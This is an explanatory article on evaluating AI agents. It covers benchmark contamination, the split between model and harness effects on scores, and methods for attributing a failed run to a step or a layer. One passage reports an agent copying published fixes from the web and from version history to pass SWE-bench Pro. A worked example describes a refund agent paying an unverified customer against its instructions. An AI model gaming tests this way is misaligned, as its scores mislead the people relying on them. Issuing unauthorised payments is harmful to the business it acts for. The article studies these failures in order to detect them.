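Under generous limits, a slow and wasteful agent no longer loses points, so readers need to see the cost beside the score. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Cost figures can also be wrong. Liu found that the recorded token count was exactly twice the true number in 70 of 134 runs from the Princeton leaderboard, because the software had counted some model calls at two levels.

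### Looking up the answer

Benchmarks built from old bugs in public projects are also weak because the fixes are already on the internet. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that the coding tool company Cursor had a model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. In 57 percent of the attempts, the agent found the fixed code on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the project's version history, which was included with the task.

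Cursor then reran the tests without these sources. It replaced each project's history with a single starting point and blocked network access, except for downloads from approved package sites.

| Benchmark and model | Standard setup | History and network removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
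| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point. Unlike the repairs to Terminal-Bench, this change distorts comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.8 Max led Claude Opus 4.6 Max on SWE-bench Multilingual by 15 points in the standard setup, but by 6 without access to the web and the history. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, went from leading Claude Opus 4.6 Max to trailing it.

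Claude Opus 4.8 Max could solve many of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Jain counts 63 percent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro as copied, or about 55 percent of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when the network was blocked. It therefore solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without help. The drop may also overstate the effect of copying, since blocking the network removes documentation that a programmer would legitimately read. Jain notes that the gap depends on the prompt and that Cursor used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench removed later history from them.

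An agent that copies the original repair also passes tests that reject other correct solutions, because the project's developers wrote those tests for that repair. This may be one reason Claude Opus 4.8 Max could score 87.1 percent on a benchmark where, given Datacurve's error rates, even a perfect programmer would score only about 76 percent.

### A nine-point gain that came from the harness

Faults like these can make a new model look better than it is, even in a company's private tests. When Buleandra tested a new model in a data analysis agent, the model beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the trajectories. The new model tended to add a `LIMIT` clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness that the old model kept running into. Arize reports that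 much of the gain disappeared after Buleandra repaired the harness.

Reading the runs in which the two models differed exposed this error, because they always diverged at the same kind of query. More trials would not have exposed it, since the new model avoided the defect consistently and repeating the test would only have made the nine-point difference look more certain. A team that had not read the runs might have paid for a new model instead of fixing a few lines of code.

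### What an evaluation has to record

Suppose the refund agent's builder changes the harness and compares the new version with the old one. The records look like this:

| Record | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Agent's harness and prompt | Version 41 | Version 42 |
| Tasks and graders | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| Memory reserved, memory limit | 2 GB, 6 GB | 2 GB, 6 GB |
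| Time limit, network access | 30 minutes, none | 30 minutes, none |
| Trials | 50 tasks, 10 trials each | 50 tasks, 10 trials each |
| Trials that the graders scored | 500 | 440 |
| Trials passed | 440 | 410 |

Based on the scores alone, 88 and 82 percent, the builder would hold back version 42. But the graders never scored 60 of its trials, and the evaluation harness counted those as failures, so its true score could be anywhere from 82 to 94 percent. The builder has to grade the missing trials from their saved trajectories before deciding whether to hold it back.

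If the graders had also changed, the builder would need to regrade the old version's trajectories with the new graders, and regrading can itself go wrong. When Liu regraded four saved sets of τ²-bench results with the benchmark's own command, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the command failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools, but still printed a score. Regrading a few trials with known verdicts first would reveal such a fault. If the memory limit, time limit or network access had changed, regrading wouldn't help, and both versions would have to run again under the same conditions.

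The more trials a team runs, the smaller the difference it can distinguish from chance, and detecting a small decline takes far more trials than most teams run. Once the missing trials have verdicts and the gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, the builder can attribute it to the change from version 41 to version 42, since nothing else in the table differs.

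## How much the model and the harness each account for

A builder whose refund agent fails too often can pay for a better model or improve the software around the current one. Researchers disagree about which helps more, and some have drawn opposite conclusions from the same leaderboard. Most of their evidence comes from coding agents, and their studies usually compare whole harnesses, so a "harness effect" includes the effects of the prompt, context rules and loop that come with the software.

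### The case for the harness

Osmani argues that when an agent does something stupid, the cause is usually visible and fixable, such as a convention the agent didn't know about or a destructive command that no code blocked. Engineers often blame the model instead and wait for the next version. Osmani quotes the company HumanLayer, which calls this "a configuration problem" rather than a model problem.

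LangChain's coding agent is the best-known example. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8 to 66.5 percent with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The original agent often wrote a solution, reread its own code and stopped. LangChain changed the prompt to tell the agent to plan, build, test and repair. It changed the context by adding code that lists the working directory at the start, warns the model about the time limit and suggests a new approach after many edits to one file. It also changed the control loop to intercept the agent's attempt to finish and remind it to check its work.

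Some of the gain may come from the model's reasoning setting. The agent scored 53.9 percent with the highest level throughout, because it often ran out of time, and 63.6 percent with the next level down. The final version uses the highest level for planning and checking and the lower one in between. Trivedy doesn't give the setting for the original 52.8 percent. LangChain also found its improvements by studying failures on the same benchmark it reports, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

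Other comparisons also find large differences between harnesses. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the best and worst harnesses for one model on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard differ by up to 19.4 points, close to the 22.8 points between Claude models in one harness. On scientific tasks, *DeltaScience* (2026) found that moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points (95 percent interval 6.7 to 15.4), while changing the model within a harness changed the score by only 5.1 to 6.0 points. The better harness still led by 8.6 points after the researchers excluded runs that timed out.

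### The case for the model

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) concludes from two coding leaderboards that "the choice of model matters far more than the choice of scaffold". One argument for this is that a model's results in other harnesses predict its result in a new one fairly well. Bulut repeatedly held back some SWE-bench Verified runs and predicted their scores from the rest. For 36 of these runs, the model and the harness both appeared in the remaining data, but never together. Predicting their scores from the average of the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, compared with 19.3 points using the average of all runs. A statistical model that also took the harness into account did no better, with an error of 7.4 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, adding the harness reduced the error only from 4.9 to 4.1 points.

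Models that perform well in one harness also tend to perform well in others. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without using any results from Terminus 2, the benchmark's basic harness. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' actual performance in Terminus 2.

A good harness can't always make up for an older model, either. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 to 317 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on which of nine harnesses it ran in. Its best result, 63.4 percent, was below the 67.6 percent that Claude 4 Opus scored in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model little more than a command line.

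### Why there is no single share

Suppose an agent passes 20 percent of its tasks, and that a better model alone would raise this to 50 percent, a better harness alone to 30 percent, and both together to 70 percent.

| | Basic harness | Better harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Better model | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Gain from the model | 30 points | 40 points | |

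If the builder upgrades the model first, the model adds 30 points and the harness then adds 20. If the builder upgrades the harness first, the harness adds 10 points and the model then adds 40. The total is 50 points either way, but the model's share is 60 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second. Ten of the points appear only when the builder makes both changes, and the data don't show which change should get credit for them. Averaging the two orders gives the model 35 points and the harness 15. This is a reasonable convention, but neither number matches the effect of any upgrade the builder could make.

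Researchers often report shares of *variance*, which measures how far scores spread around their average. For these four scores, the model accounts for 83 percent of the variance, the harness for 15 percent, and their interaction for 2 percent. The harness's share looks smaller because variance squares differences, which gives large effects extra weight. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, includes the interaction in its "harness share", which would be 17 percent here.

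Even the size of the interaction depends on whether the effects are measured in percentage points or in odds. A 20 percent success rate means odds of 1 to 4. The better model multiplies these odds by 4 and the better harness by about 1.7. If the two effects multiplied, both upgrades together would give a success rate of 63 percent, leaving 7 points of the 70 percent to explain. Adding the percentage-point gains would give 60 percent, leaving 10 points.

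### Bulut's estimate

Bulut works with odds, using an equation from the statistics of school and psychological tests:

logit *P*(run *a* solves task *j*) = *μ*ₘ + *γ*ₛ + *δ*ₐ − *b*ⱼ

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. The equation adds the model's ability (*μ*), the harness's contribution (*γ*) and an adjustment for the pair (*δ*), then subtracts the task's difficulty (*b*). If the agent's total ability equals the difficulty, it has a 50 percent chance of success. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two more raise it to 88 percent. Bulut estimates how widely *μ*, *γ* and *δ* vary and reports each one's share of their combined variance. The brackets in the table give 95 percent intervals where Bulut calculated them.

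| Runs included | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs with one named model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and harnesses cross | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs where models and harnesses cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

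The split for all 166 runs is hard to trust. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses have only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own harness and scores 75 percent, we can't tell how much each contributed to the score. The split then depends mainly on the statistical assumptions. Bulut therefore kept removing models that appeared in only one harness, and harnesses that had only one model, until there were no more of either. This left only 10 models and 10 harnesses, which is why the intervals are so wide. On these runs, the harness's contribution wasn't statistically significant.

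Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives more reliable figures because more than half of its models were tested in several harnesses and most runs include five attempts per task. Its leaderboard also grades every submission with the same evaluation software.

The pair term includes the effect of some harnesses suiting one model better than another, but also random variation between runs and differences hidden behind the same label, such as a newer harness version or more attempts. It is also sensitive to bad data. Two SWE-bench runs had faulty result files, and including them would have increased the variance of the pair term on all runs more than fivefold.

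Harnesses make more difference than their 14 percent share suggests. On the 35 runs, the variance for the model is six times that for the harness (5.11 against 0.85), but the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the effects, is only about 2.5 times as large (2.26 against 0.92). On a task that an average combination solves half the time, a model one standard deviation above average would succeed 91 percent of the time, and a harness one standard deviation above average 72 percent of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the corresponding figures are 82 and 62 percent. The gain on a whole benchmark would be smaller, because many tasks are too easy or too hard for the change to matter.

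These effects may not be causal. Teams choose their model and harness together, and a team that can build a good harness may also be quicker to adopt the best model.

### A 15-point range for the same model

Liu and colleagues also analysed SWE-bench Verified but emphasised the harness. They used 134 submissions, of which only 61 named a single model in a usable form. For models that appeared in at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst result was 15.6 points. For harnesses with at least two models, the median gap between models was 12.0 points. When the same model and harness were submitted more than once, the median gap was 5.4 points. The scores of the top 30 submissions spanned only 8.8 points.

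Random variation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the typical gap between harnesses. But the comparison between repeats uses only five combinations, and one of them, EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a gap of 23 points. Its three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so one label covered very different versions of the agent.

The gap between the best and worst results also grows with the number of results. If results follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two harnesses and 3.0 for nine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with nine harnesses, has the largest gap in the audit, at 29.8 points. Teams probably also tend to try models of similar strength in their own harness, which would keep the gaps between models small.

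Liu and colleagues then tested whether the advantage of one harness over another depends on the model, and found that it differed significantly between models in six of nine comparisons. EPAM's agent solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. In other comparisons the order reversed. For example, EPAM's agent beat the harness Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o. So a builder can't correct a leaderboard score for the harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

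Bulut found that two models swapped rank between harnesses in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gap was small both times. The two results are compatible because the size of a harness's advantage often depends on the model, but the stronger of two models usually stays ahead.

### How far a ranking carries over to another harness

Someone choosing a model from a leaderboard needs to know whether the models would rank the same in their own harness. Hardy and colleagues studied this using 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses, from nine benchmarks on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They scored the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed combination of model and harness, scored 0.94 to 0.99 when they had to hold on new tasks. Rankings of the models alone, which had to hold in other harnesses as well as on new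 tasks, scored only 0.15 to 0.84.

On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results, the models ranked similarly under two harnesses, with an agreement of 0.85. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the agreement was only 0.15, although the interval runs from nearly 0 to 0.58.

Adding tasks can't solve this problem if a ranking uses only a few harnesses. With unlimited tasks and *n* harnesses, the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark approaches a ceiling:

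ceiling = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(model × harness) / *n*)

*V*(model) is the variance of the differences between models that persist across harnesses, and *V*(model × harness) is the variance of the advantages a model has only in a particular harness. The harness's average effect doesn't appear because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change how the models rank.

Hardy and colleagues' combined estimates for the nine benchmarks give about 0.88 for *V*(model) on a typical benchmark and 0.43 for *V*(model × harness). With one harness, the ceiling is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.43), or 0.67. With three, the 0.43 is divided by three, and the ceiling is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.14), or 0.86. The table compares this with other uses of a ranking. The last row uses Bulut's variances from the 35 SWE-bench runs.

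| What the ranking should predict | Ceiling with one harness | Ceiling with three harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| The order on the same benchmark in other harnesses | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| The order on other agent benchmarks, after testing on one | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| The order on other agent benchmarks, after testing on nine | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| The order on SWE-bench Verified in other harnesses | 0.94 | 0.98 |

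Testing in three harnesses instead of one raises the ceiling in the first row by 0.19. By comparison, Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of their benchmarks, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that models and harnesses have typical effects of almost the same size, with standard deviations of 0.78 for models and 0.79 for harnesses. But the harness estimate is very uncertain (its interval runs from 0.06 to 1.74) because 11 of the 13 harnesses appeared on only one benchmark. Some of the difference between harnesses may also come from grading errors, since this leaderboard's grader never scored about half of one harness's τ-bench conversations. Hardy and colleagues found somewhat better evidence that harnesses change which tasks an agent solves. They estimate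 an 84 percent probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the harness than on the model.

### NanoHarness: building up a harness from parts

Leaderboards contain whatever combinations people choose to submit. Hu and colleagues instead ran every combination of ten models, two harnesses and three coding benchmarks. Five models came from the Qwen family and five from the DeepSeek family, all with reasoning switched off. The harnesses were mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full product with many tools. The agents repaired bugs in SWE-bench Pro (300 tasks), rebuilt whole programs from scratch in ProgramBench (70) and used existing projects to complete varied assignments in GitTaskBench (54).

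On bug repair, OpenCode, the more complex harness, helped stronger models less. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, OpenCode barely helped the weakest model and helped the middle ones more. With the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 34.3 percent against mini-SWE-agent's 33.7. Similarly, in the public SWE-bench Verified results, the harness OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

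On the other two benchmarks, OpenCode helped the stronger models more. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with it. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of work. A bug repair follows a familiar sequence and usually changes a few functions, so a strong model can manage with a command line. Models may also have been trained on such tasks, which can reduce their need for a specialised harness. Rebuilding a program may take tens of thousands of lines of code, and GitTaskBench requires the agent to plan its own procedure. A complex harness offers more ways to organise this work, but a weak model can't use them well. The stronger model did use tools more intensively on bug repair in OpenCode, where Qwen3.7-Max made 72 tool calls per task and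 Qwen3-Max made 40, in about the same number of steps. Hu and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly, for instance by using bug repairs that models couldn't have seen in training.

To find out which parts of a harness help, the researchers built NanoHarness. It starts with mini-SWE-agent and adds components that they can switch on separately:

- **File tools** read, write, edit and find files.
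- **Planning** keeps a short to-do list in the context.
- **Skills** are written procedures, for example for diagnosing a failed build, that the model can load when it needs them.
- **Context compression** saves long tool results to files and shows the model only a preview. If the history still gets too long, it shortens or summarises it.
- **General subagents** are helper agents for the usual stages of software development, such as design, coding and testing.
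- **Task-specific subagents** study how the original program behaves, compare the copy with it and review the result before submission.

Every version ran on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with two models. The table shows the changes in score and input tokens relative to mini-SWE-agent, which scored 42.9 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Input tokens (Qwen, DeepSeek) |
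|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.9 | +4.5 | +7%, −10% |
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 | +8%, +19% |
| Planning | Small gain | Small gain | +21%, +4% |
| Skills | Small gain | Larger gain than with Qwen | +13%, +3% |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss | +10%, +52% |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 | −54%, −77% |
| All components | +7.4 | +6.2 | +16%, +7% |

The complete NanoHarness achieved about 85 percent of OpenCode's gain over mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code scored highest with both models, but was only 1.4 to 2.1 points ahead of NanoHarness. A few components therefore seem to account for much of what a commercial harness adds on these tasks.

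Adding subagents doesn't necessarily improve an agent's score. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the general subagents raised the number of tool calls by 83 percent, slightly more than the task-specific ones did, yet lowered the score. The task-specific subagents compared the copy with the original, which is what this benchmark rewards, so they would probably be less useful for other work.

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss from context compression to missing requirements and debugging details. The previews of long tool results may have done more damage than summaries of the history. In most runs, the harness probably had little reason to summarise, because the average call without compression held about 38,000 tokens with Qwen3.7-Max and 71,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far below the 350,000-token budget for the history. The agents also stopped much earlier with compression, after 62 steps instead of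 104 with Qwen3.7-Max and 54 instead of 142 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which accounts for much of the saving in tokens. Belcak and colleagues found that compaction did little harm on SWE-bench Verified, but they used different methods and much shorter tasks.

The failed runs show how the useful components helped. Some agents in mini-SWE-agent repeatedly tried the original program without covering its main functions, then ran out of budget and finished in a hurry. Others tried it only a few times before they started writing. While copying `jq`, a data-processing tool, an agent in mini-SWE-agent tried the original 133 times and passed 25 percent of the tests. In NanoHarness, it tried the original 43 times and passed 68 percent. For `calcurse`, a calendar program, the agent made 3 trials and passed 62 percent of the tests in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 45 trials and 75 percent in NanoHarness. The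 researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, but the task-specific subagents also made both extremes less common across all tasks with Qwen3.7-Max.

The component results cover only two models and one benchmark. The researchers cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money, and the lower limit may favour harnesses that get more done in each step.

### Why the estimates differ

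The range of models compared probably matters most. Bulut's SWE-bench data cover almost three years, in which models improved greatly. If someone compared only current models, and the standard deviation of their abilities were a third as large, the model variance would fall from 5.11 to 0.57. With the same harnesses, the shares would be 33 percent for the model, 49 percent for the harness and 18 percent for the pair. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about leaderboards on which the leading models are close together.

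When models score close together, a change of harness can easily reverse their order. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested models in three deliberately different harnesses on long coding tasks. Within a harness, changing the model moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points, and the order of two models reversed between harnesses in six of nine comparisons. These results are a good reason to distrust small leads on a leaderboard, but they don't show that a harness could close the gap between models of different generations.

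Some results come from very small samples. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses on τ-bench and attributed 2.9 percent of the variance in results to the harness and 0.8 percent to the model. But they ran each combination only once on each of 15 tasks, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The largest change for one model, 0.267, is four tasks out of 15.

The studies also calculate their percentages from different totals. Bulut's total excludes variance from task difficulty, while Zhang and colleagues include it, which makes both of Zhang's percentages small. *DeltaScience* attributes 52 percent of the variance to task difficulty and 16 percent to the model and harness together. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured whether agents behaved safely rather than whether they succeeded. Across its 60,112 results, the harness alone accounted for about 0.5 percent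 of the variance, and its interaction with the benchmark accounted for another 1.5 percent. Neither figure is comparable with Bulut's 14 percent.

Researchers disagree on where the model ends and the harness begins. Hardy and colleagues count the same model with high and minimal reasoning as two models, while Trivedy counts the choice of reasoning level as part of the harness. Crediting LangChain's gain from adjusting that level to the model instead of the harness would change the share attributed to each, even though the agent would be the same. Studies that run harnesses on different machines can also mistake the effect of a memory limit for that of the harness.

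A harness can handle so much of a task that the choice of model no longer affects the result. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for collecting trade records, the original harness repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. On one task, seven models produced identical, fully correct data with this harness. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still got everything right, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1 and two scored 0. The original harness made the benchmark useless for comparing models, but it is the better design for someone who only needs the records, because a cheap model does as well as an expensive one.

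### Consistency and the separate layers

Nearly all these studies measure average success rather than consistency. Terminal-Bench 2.0's five attempts per task would allow a comparison of pass^k between harnesses, but Bulut used them to estimate ability. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measured valid completion separately from task success across six benchmarks and found that different model-harness pairs did best on the two measures. A builder who picks a harness for its average score may therefore not get the most reliable one.

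The builder of the refund agent can measure how much the model and the harness each contribute by testing the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. With 50 tasks and 10 trials per task, the four combinations take 2,000 trials. That is enough to fill in a table like the one with 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent and to calculate pass^k for every cell. The builder then doesn't need a general estimate of each one's share. If the shop has to keep its current model, the builder needs to know how much the new harness adds to that model's performance.

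Separating the effects of the prompt, the context rules, the tools and the loop is harder. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode changes all four, and even NanoHarness's file tools come with descriptions that the model has to read. Testing an old and a new version of each part with two models would require 32 combinations.

Most builders can change only one part at a time, so their results depend on the harness they start with. Hu and colleagues added each component to a minimal harness, which measures what it contributes without the others. File tools and task-specific subagents gained Qwen3.7-Max a total of 10.5 points when added separately, but all the components together gained only 7.4. Removing one component at a time from the complete NanoHarness would measure what each adds when the others are already present. It would also show whether context compression still hurts performance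 when subagents handle part of the work in their own contexts. Removal is the more useful test for an agent already in use, because it shows what the agent would lose without each part.

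## Finding the step and the layer responsible for a failed run

Removing a component from an agent shows what that component contributes on average, but doesn't explain why one run failed. Suppose the refund agent pays 140 dollars to a customer whose identity it never confirmed. After ruling out a grading error, the builder still has to find which step went wrong, which layer let it happen, and where to make the repair, and the three answers can differ.

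### One bad refund with several causes

In this run, `process_refund` has no limit yet, and the system prompt contains the rule "refund at most 100 dollars, and only after checking identity". After the customer asks for the money, the trajectory has four steps:

1. The model calls `verify_identity`, and the call times out.
2. The model promises the customer a full refund.
3. The model calls `process_refund` for 140 dollars, and the money goes out.
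4. The model calls `send_confirmation` and finishes.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers it a mistake to blame the step that carries out a harmful action, because the agent usually decided on the action in an earlier step. By that reasoning, the fault lies in step 2, although step 3 is the obvious choice. Step 1 could also be blamed, since the trouble began with a check that never finished.

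To find the layer, the builder needs the exact input to each call and the code that handled it, as well as the trajectory.

| Suspect | Evidence that would point to it | Repair that would have prevented the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions don't cover a check that times out, or another line promises full refunds for broken goods | State that without a completed check there is no refund, and delete the conflicting line |
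| Context | The input to step 3 lacks the time-out, or contains a summary with the words "identity confirmed" | Keep the result of the check in every call |
| Tool | A test call for 140 dollars and an unverified customer also pays | Make the function reject such calls |
| Loop | After the time-out, the harness simply called the model again | Repeat the check once, then pass the case to a member of staff |
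| Evaluation | No test includes a time-out, or the grader ignores the missing check | Add such a test and hold back versions that fail it |
| Model | The input was clear, complete and correct, but the model still requests the payment in repeated trials and another model doesn't | Switch to the other model, or train this one |

Several rows can be true of the same run. The tool row is true here whatever else went wrong, because the function allowed payments of any amount to anyone. If a cause is anything without which the failure would not have happened, the missing limit is a cause. The vague instruction is also a cause if a clearer one would have stopped the model.

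Blame depends on which changes someone considers. A person who can edit only the prompt will look for a fault in the prompt. Automatic methods have the same limitation. *Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that attributes each failed run to the prompt, a tool, a missing skill, the control code or the memory. A sixth label, `agent_error`, is for failures that still seem to be the model's fault after the program has checked the other five causes, and these failures lead to no harness repair. No label covers evaluation, so the program cannot report that a missing test let the fault through.

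The best place for a repair may also be far from the first mistake. A limit inside `process_refund` acts at step 3, after the agent has made its bad promise, but it would stop the payment whichever cause in the table led the model to request it.

### Labels from reading the trajectory

The easiest method is to have a person or a model read the trajectory and label what went wrong. MAST, a 2025 classification based on 150 trajectories, has 14 types of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that MAST's developers reported frequent verification failures in successful runs too. A label that also fits many successful runs can't by itself explain a failure. The developers tested changes to the design of whole systems, which brought gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percent, but they did not test whether the label on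 any single run was right.

Who&When, also from 2025, requires a more precise answer. It contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, and experts marked the earliest step responsible for each failure. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which a model identifies that step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which the step it identifies belongs to the right agent. Finding the right agent is easier because one agent may take many steps. The best method in the original study had a step accuracy of about 14 percent.

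Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results for newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The benchmark's short runs average 9 steps and its long runs average 29.

| Model | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
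| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are based on 63 short and 28 long runs, so a gap of 3.6 points on the long runs is a difference of one run. The improvement since 2025 is still large, but even the best of these models identifies the wrong step in about half of the short runs and three fifths of the long ones.

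When a model misidentifies the step that caused a failure, it often picks one nearby. In one test in *DeFA* (2026), a model that examined the steps one by one found the exact step in 27.2 percent of the Who&When runs but came within three steps in 60.9 percent. A near miss is good enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but much less useful to a program that restarts the agent at the step named.

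Models often choose a step that is too late, because the consequences of an error can be easier to notice than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. The paper's method scores every step for suspicious signs, then passes part of each late step's score back to the earlier steps it draws on. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the method found the right step in 47.6 percent of short runs and 34.5 percent of long ones, though Zheng and colleagues used a different selection of runs.

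All these figures assume that each failure has one correct label. In March 2026, a benchmark by In, Kim and colleagues, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested that assumption. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs, marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

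The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of a good strategy. An expert who expects the agent to search the web first will object to a step that starts with code, while another will accept it, and both can defend their answer. In and colleagues argue that models do poorly on Who&When mainly because it accepts only one answer, and they found that several models ranked the suspicious steps much as the experts did. Their criticism of the benchmark is fair, but agreement with experts doesn't show that changing a highly ranked step would have changed the outcome.

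Who&When Pro, from 2026, avoids the problem by using planted errors. Its developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. The labels are much more reliable, though a planted error may be easier to find than one an agent makes by itself.

### Replaying a run with one change

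Counterfactual replay can test a diagnosis instead of comparing it with a label. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) defines a *causal responsibility score* for each step. A model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the program reruns everything after it with each correction. The step scores 1 if any correction makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. Several steps in a run can score 1.

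CausalFlow found a successful correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. The share ranged from 21.9 percent on difficult web searches to 52.4 percent on school mathematics. For the two sets of web-search tasks, which account for 181 of the corrections, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, instead of the program executing it. The correction prompt also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered results on the difficult searches by 21 points.

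The score also doesn't account for luck. Suppose a run would succeed 20 percent of the time if the agent just tried again from a certain step. With three attempts, there would be a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) that the step scored 1, even if the corrections were useless.

Shah's Causal Agent Replay measures this randomness. It keeps everything before a step fixed, has the same model decide that step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and compares how often the run fails with the original outcome. Redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones, so a harmless first step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the last step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference, because the outcome is settled after that.

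When two mistakes cause a failure together, testing them separately counts some of the blame twice. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the agent decides again. Redoing either step alone lowers the chance of failure from 100 to 30 percent, so each seems responsible for 70 points. But redoing both lowers it to 9 percent, a drop of only 91 points. Shah splits those 91 points by averaging each step's effect over the two possible orders. A step removes 70 points if it is redone first and 21 if it is redone second, so each is assigned 45.5. In a simulation with these odds, the method's estimates were 44 and 45. Shah tested it only on such simulations, where the right answer was known in advance, and leaves out tools with real side effects.

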